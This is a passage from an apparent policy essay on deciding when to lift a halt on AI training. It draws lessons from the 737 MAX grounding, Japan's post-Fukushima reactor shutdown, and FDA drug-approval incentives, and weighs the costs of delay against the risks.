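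The grounding of the Boeing 737 Max was the longest of any jetliner in American history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*). Boeing had 450 finished jets that it couldn't deliver (Business Traveler USA, 2020, *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max*). Airlines had to keep flying older planes that burned more fuel, and went without the extra seats they had ordered. When the pandemic emptied their flights, they were glad to put off deliveries (Law360, *Aviation Watch*). The halt loss (H) therefore fell sharply in early 2020, although the aircraft had not changed, and the FAA could more easily justify asking for more evidence. A reviewer of an AI halt should likewise recalculate H at every review.

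The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, but the decision covered only American airlines. They had to install the changes and complete the training before flying, and the FAA continued to inspect each newly built aircraft itself, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Foreign regulators had once tended to follow the FAA closely, as Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020) noted. This time they had seen the same data from Boeing but made their own decisions. The European Union's regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and China's did not until that December.

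When each country's regulator decides separately whether an aircraft can fly again, one regulator's mistake is less likely to put a dangerous aircraft in the air everywhere, but a wrongful halt lasts longer for some airlines. Separate decisions would give weaker protection against dangerous AI. A country can keep a 737 MAX out of its airspace by refusing to clear it, but a dangerous AI model could attack computers in countries whose regulators would not have allowed its training to resume.

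The FAA's chief said he had "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft, according to Flying, but victims' families criticised the review and the agency's close ties with Boeing. No test could justify complete certainty, and a reviewer who promises it will find it hard to lift any halt honestly. Still, the FAA had unusually good grounds for confidence. Investigators could trace the crashes to particular parts and lines of software, and engineers could change them. The aircraft that returned to service was also the same one they had tested, whereas an AI model keeps changing once its training resumes.

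The harm from a mistake was also limited, because each crash could kill only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, and regulators could ground the fleet again. If Airbus sold more planes during the grounding, Boeing's shareholders lost money, but passengers were in no more danger. So a regulator could leave competition out of H for the 737 MAX, but a reviewer of an AI halt often can't.

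### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity became more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died as a result.

The shutdown raised electricity prices for reasons unrelated to demand, so the study could use the increase to measure how much higher prices reduced consumption. It then looked at deaths at different temperatures and found that lower consumption led to more deaths in very cold weather, presumably because people heated their homes less.

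In a summary, Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,362 deaths to the accident, including 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. When they extrapolated their results to the whole country, they found that higher electricity prices had probably killed more people than that within four years. Prices stayed high after the study ended, so the death toll from them would have kept rising.

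The comparison is flawed because the shutdown could only prevent future accidents, not the one in 2011. Correcting for this does not help the case for the shutdown much. If four years of higher prices killed at least as many people as the accident, the shutdown saved lives on balance only if Japan could otherwise have expected more than one such accident every four years. That seems very unlikely, even for reactors in an earthquake zone. The possibility of a much worse accident near a large city could change this conclusion, as could the value of the homes and land that people lose.

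The estimate may also not hold for the rest of the country, outside the places studied. The effect of prices is hard to separate from other changes after the disaster, such as public appeals to save electricity. On the other hand, the estimate counts only deaths in cold weather, and including any deaths from pollution caused by the extra fossil fuel would make the shutdown look worse. The later abstract, in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (*Journal of Health Economics*, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident.

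The harm from the reactor shutdown was so indirect that no death certificate would have listed the shutdown as the cause, and economists took years to find the effect. Any deaths from a long AI halt, for example because a drug arrived late, would be even harder to detect, because electricity prices and temperatures are on record but nobody can observe the discoveries that a halted model would have made.

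The breadth of the shutdown also mattered. After one accident, Japan shut down every reactor in the country, including those with much lower risks. It could have reduced the number of deaths without restarting the riskier reactors, either by keeping the safer ones running or by subsidising heating for people who couldn't afford it. An AI reviewer has similar options, such as stopping only the runs that share a fault.

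However, the nuclear case is a weak argument for resuming AI training quickly. Reactors of broadly similar designs had been running for decades, so engineers could estimate how often serious accidents happen, and even a very bad accident would have left most of the world unharmed. Japan's shutdown also gave foreign power companies few advantages that could endanger people in Japan. Developers can't assume that accidents involving a new AI model would be rare or that the damage would be limited.

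### Why regulators may prefer delay

If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, and newspapers and politicians can hold the agency responsible. If it delays a good drug, most of the people who die never learn that it could have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says they lie in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA is too cautious as a result. CEI's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* makes the same argument and quotes a former head of the FDA who called the agency "a slow-moving target that bleeds profusely when hit". Both organisations campaign for less regulation, but the incentive they describe is real.

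The usual evidence that this caution is expensive is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). In 1962 Congress required companies to prove to the FDA that new drugs worked. The number of drugs with new active ingredients fell from about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases. The size of the loss depends on how much of the fall the law caused, since companies might also have been running out of easy discoveries. The study also doesn't show why the FDA was strict, because Congress had written the requirement.

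The best-known examples of each mistake are uncertain too. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) cites an FDA scientist's memorandum that linked the painkiller Vioxx to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. For the opposite mistake, it cites a claim that the late arrival of a heart drug cost more than 10,000 American lives a year, but Carpenter and Ting found no rigorous method behind the claim and no study confirming it. Consumer safety groups tend to press for slower drug approval, but patient groups tend to press for faster approval, so the people who would benefit from a drug sometimes have advocates.

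The FDA's caution also hasn't stopped it from approving drugs with unexpected dangers. Half of a sample of 196 drugs it approved between 1976 and 1985 later needed serious label changes. In a later sample of 1,071 drugs, about 6 per cent left the market in at least one other highly developed country after the FDA had approved them. A label change doesn't prove that approval was wrong, since the drug may still do more good than harm, but these figures suggest that a reputation for strictness is weak evidence of a low error rate.

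Carpenter and Ting argue that a regulator's errors also depend on which companies apply and when. In their model, a company knows more than the regulator about its product and can apply, run another test or give up. Companies with good early results tend to apply first. If testing is cheap for a company, the regulator can therefore treat a long series of tests as a bad sign, because a company with a good product would probably have applied sooner. If testing is expensive, the companies that persist are more likely to have good products, so the regulator becomes more trusting and approves more bad products after long testing.

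The data support part of this. Among drugs with long development times from large, experienced companies, those from the most experienced were less likely to leave a foreign market later. The evidence for drugs with short development times was less consistent. For AI, Carpenter and Ting's model suggests that a reviewer should be wary when a rich developer that can easily afford another test asks to lift a halt after many months of testing. But the developer may have used the delay to build better safeguards, a possibility the model leaves out.

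### Pressure in the other direction

Drug companies lose money when reviews take longer, and they have pushed for speed. Under a 1992 law they pay the FDA a fee with each application, and in return the agency aims to finish 90 per cent of standard reviews within 12 months and 90 per cent of priority reviews within six. The fee has ranged from about $240,000 to $1 million. The FDA estimated that a company might earn an average of $10 million from each extra month on the market, which is at least ten times the fee.

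The FDA planned to use the money to hire 600 more reviewers, who could shorten wrongful delays without making reviews less careful. The deadlines are riskier, for the same reason that a strict expiry date on a halt is risky. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Carpenter traces the flaws in the American system to laws that tried to balance safety against speed, and not just to greedy companies or incompetent officials. In their own data, Carpenter and Ting found that the 1992 law had no consistent effect on the number of bad approvals.

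Companies' finances also affect what they submit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses estimates of trial costs, likely profits and companies' risk tolerance to assess how many ineffective drugs the FDA approves. If approval is worth enough, a company may pay for a trial it expects to fail, because an ineffective drug still has a small chance of passing. An AI developer that stands to make billions of dollars from restarting training has an even stronger reason to seek approval when it expects to be refused.

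In 2026 AI developers decided when to end their own halts, so the pressure to resume training was probably stronger than the pressure to stay halted. A government regulator with the power to block training would have the FDA's reasons to err towards delay. But the halted developer would lobby to resume, and it would have far more money than a patient waiting for an unknown drug.

A regulator that fears blame may demand more caution than H and R justify, without saying so. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest a way to expose this. An advisory board of patients, doctors, drug company executives and officials would estimate the cost of each mistake, and FDA officials alone would decide whether to approve the drug. A similar board for AI could publish its estimates of H and R before anyone saw the retest results. The reviewer would then have to explain any decision to keep or lift a halt that departed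 from those estimates.
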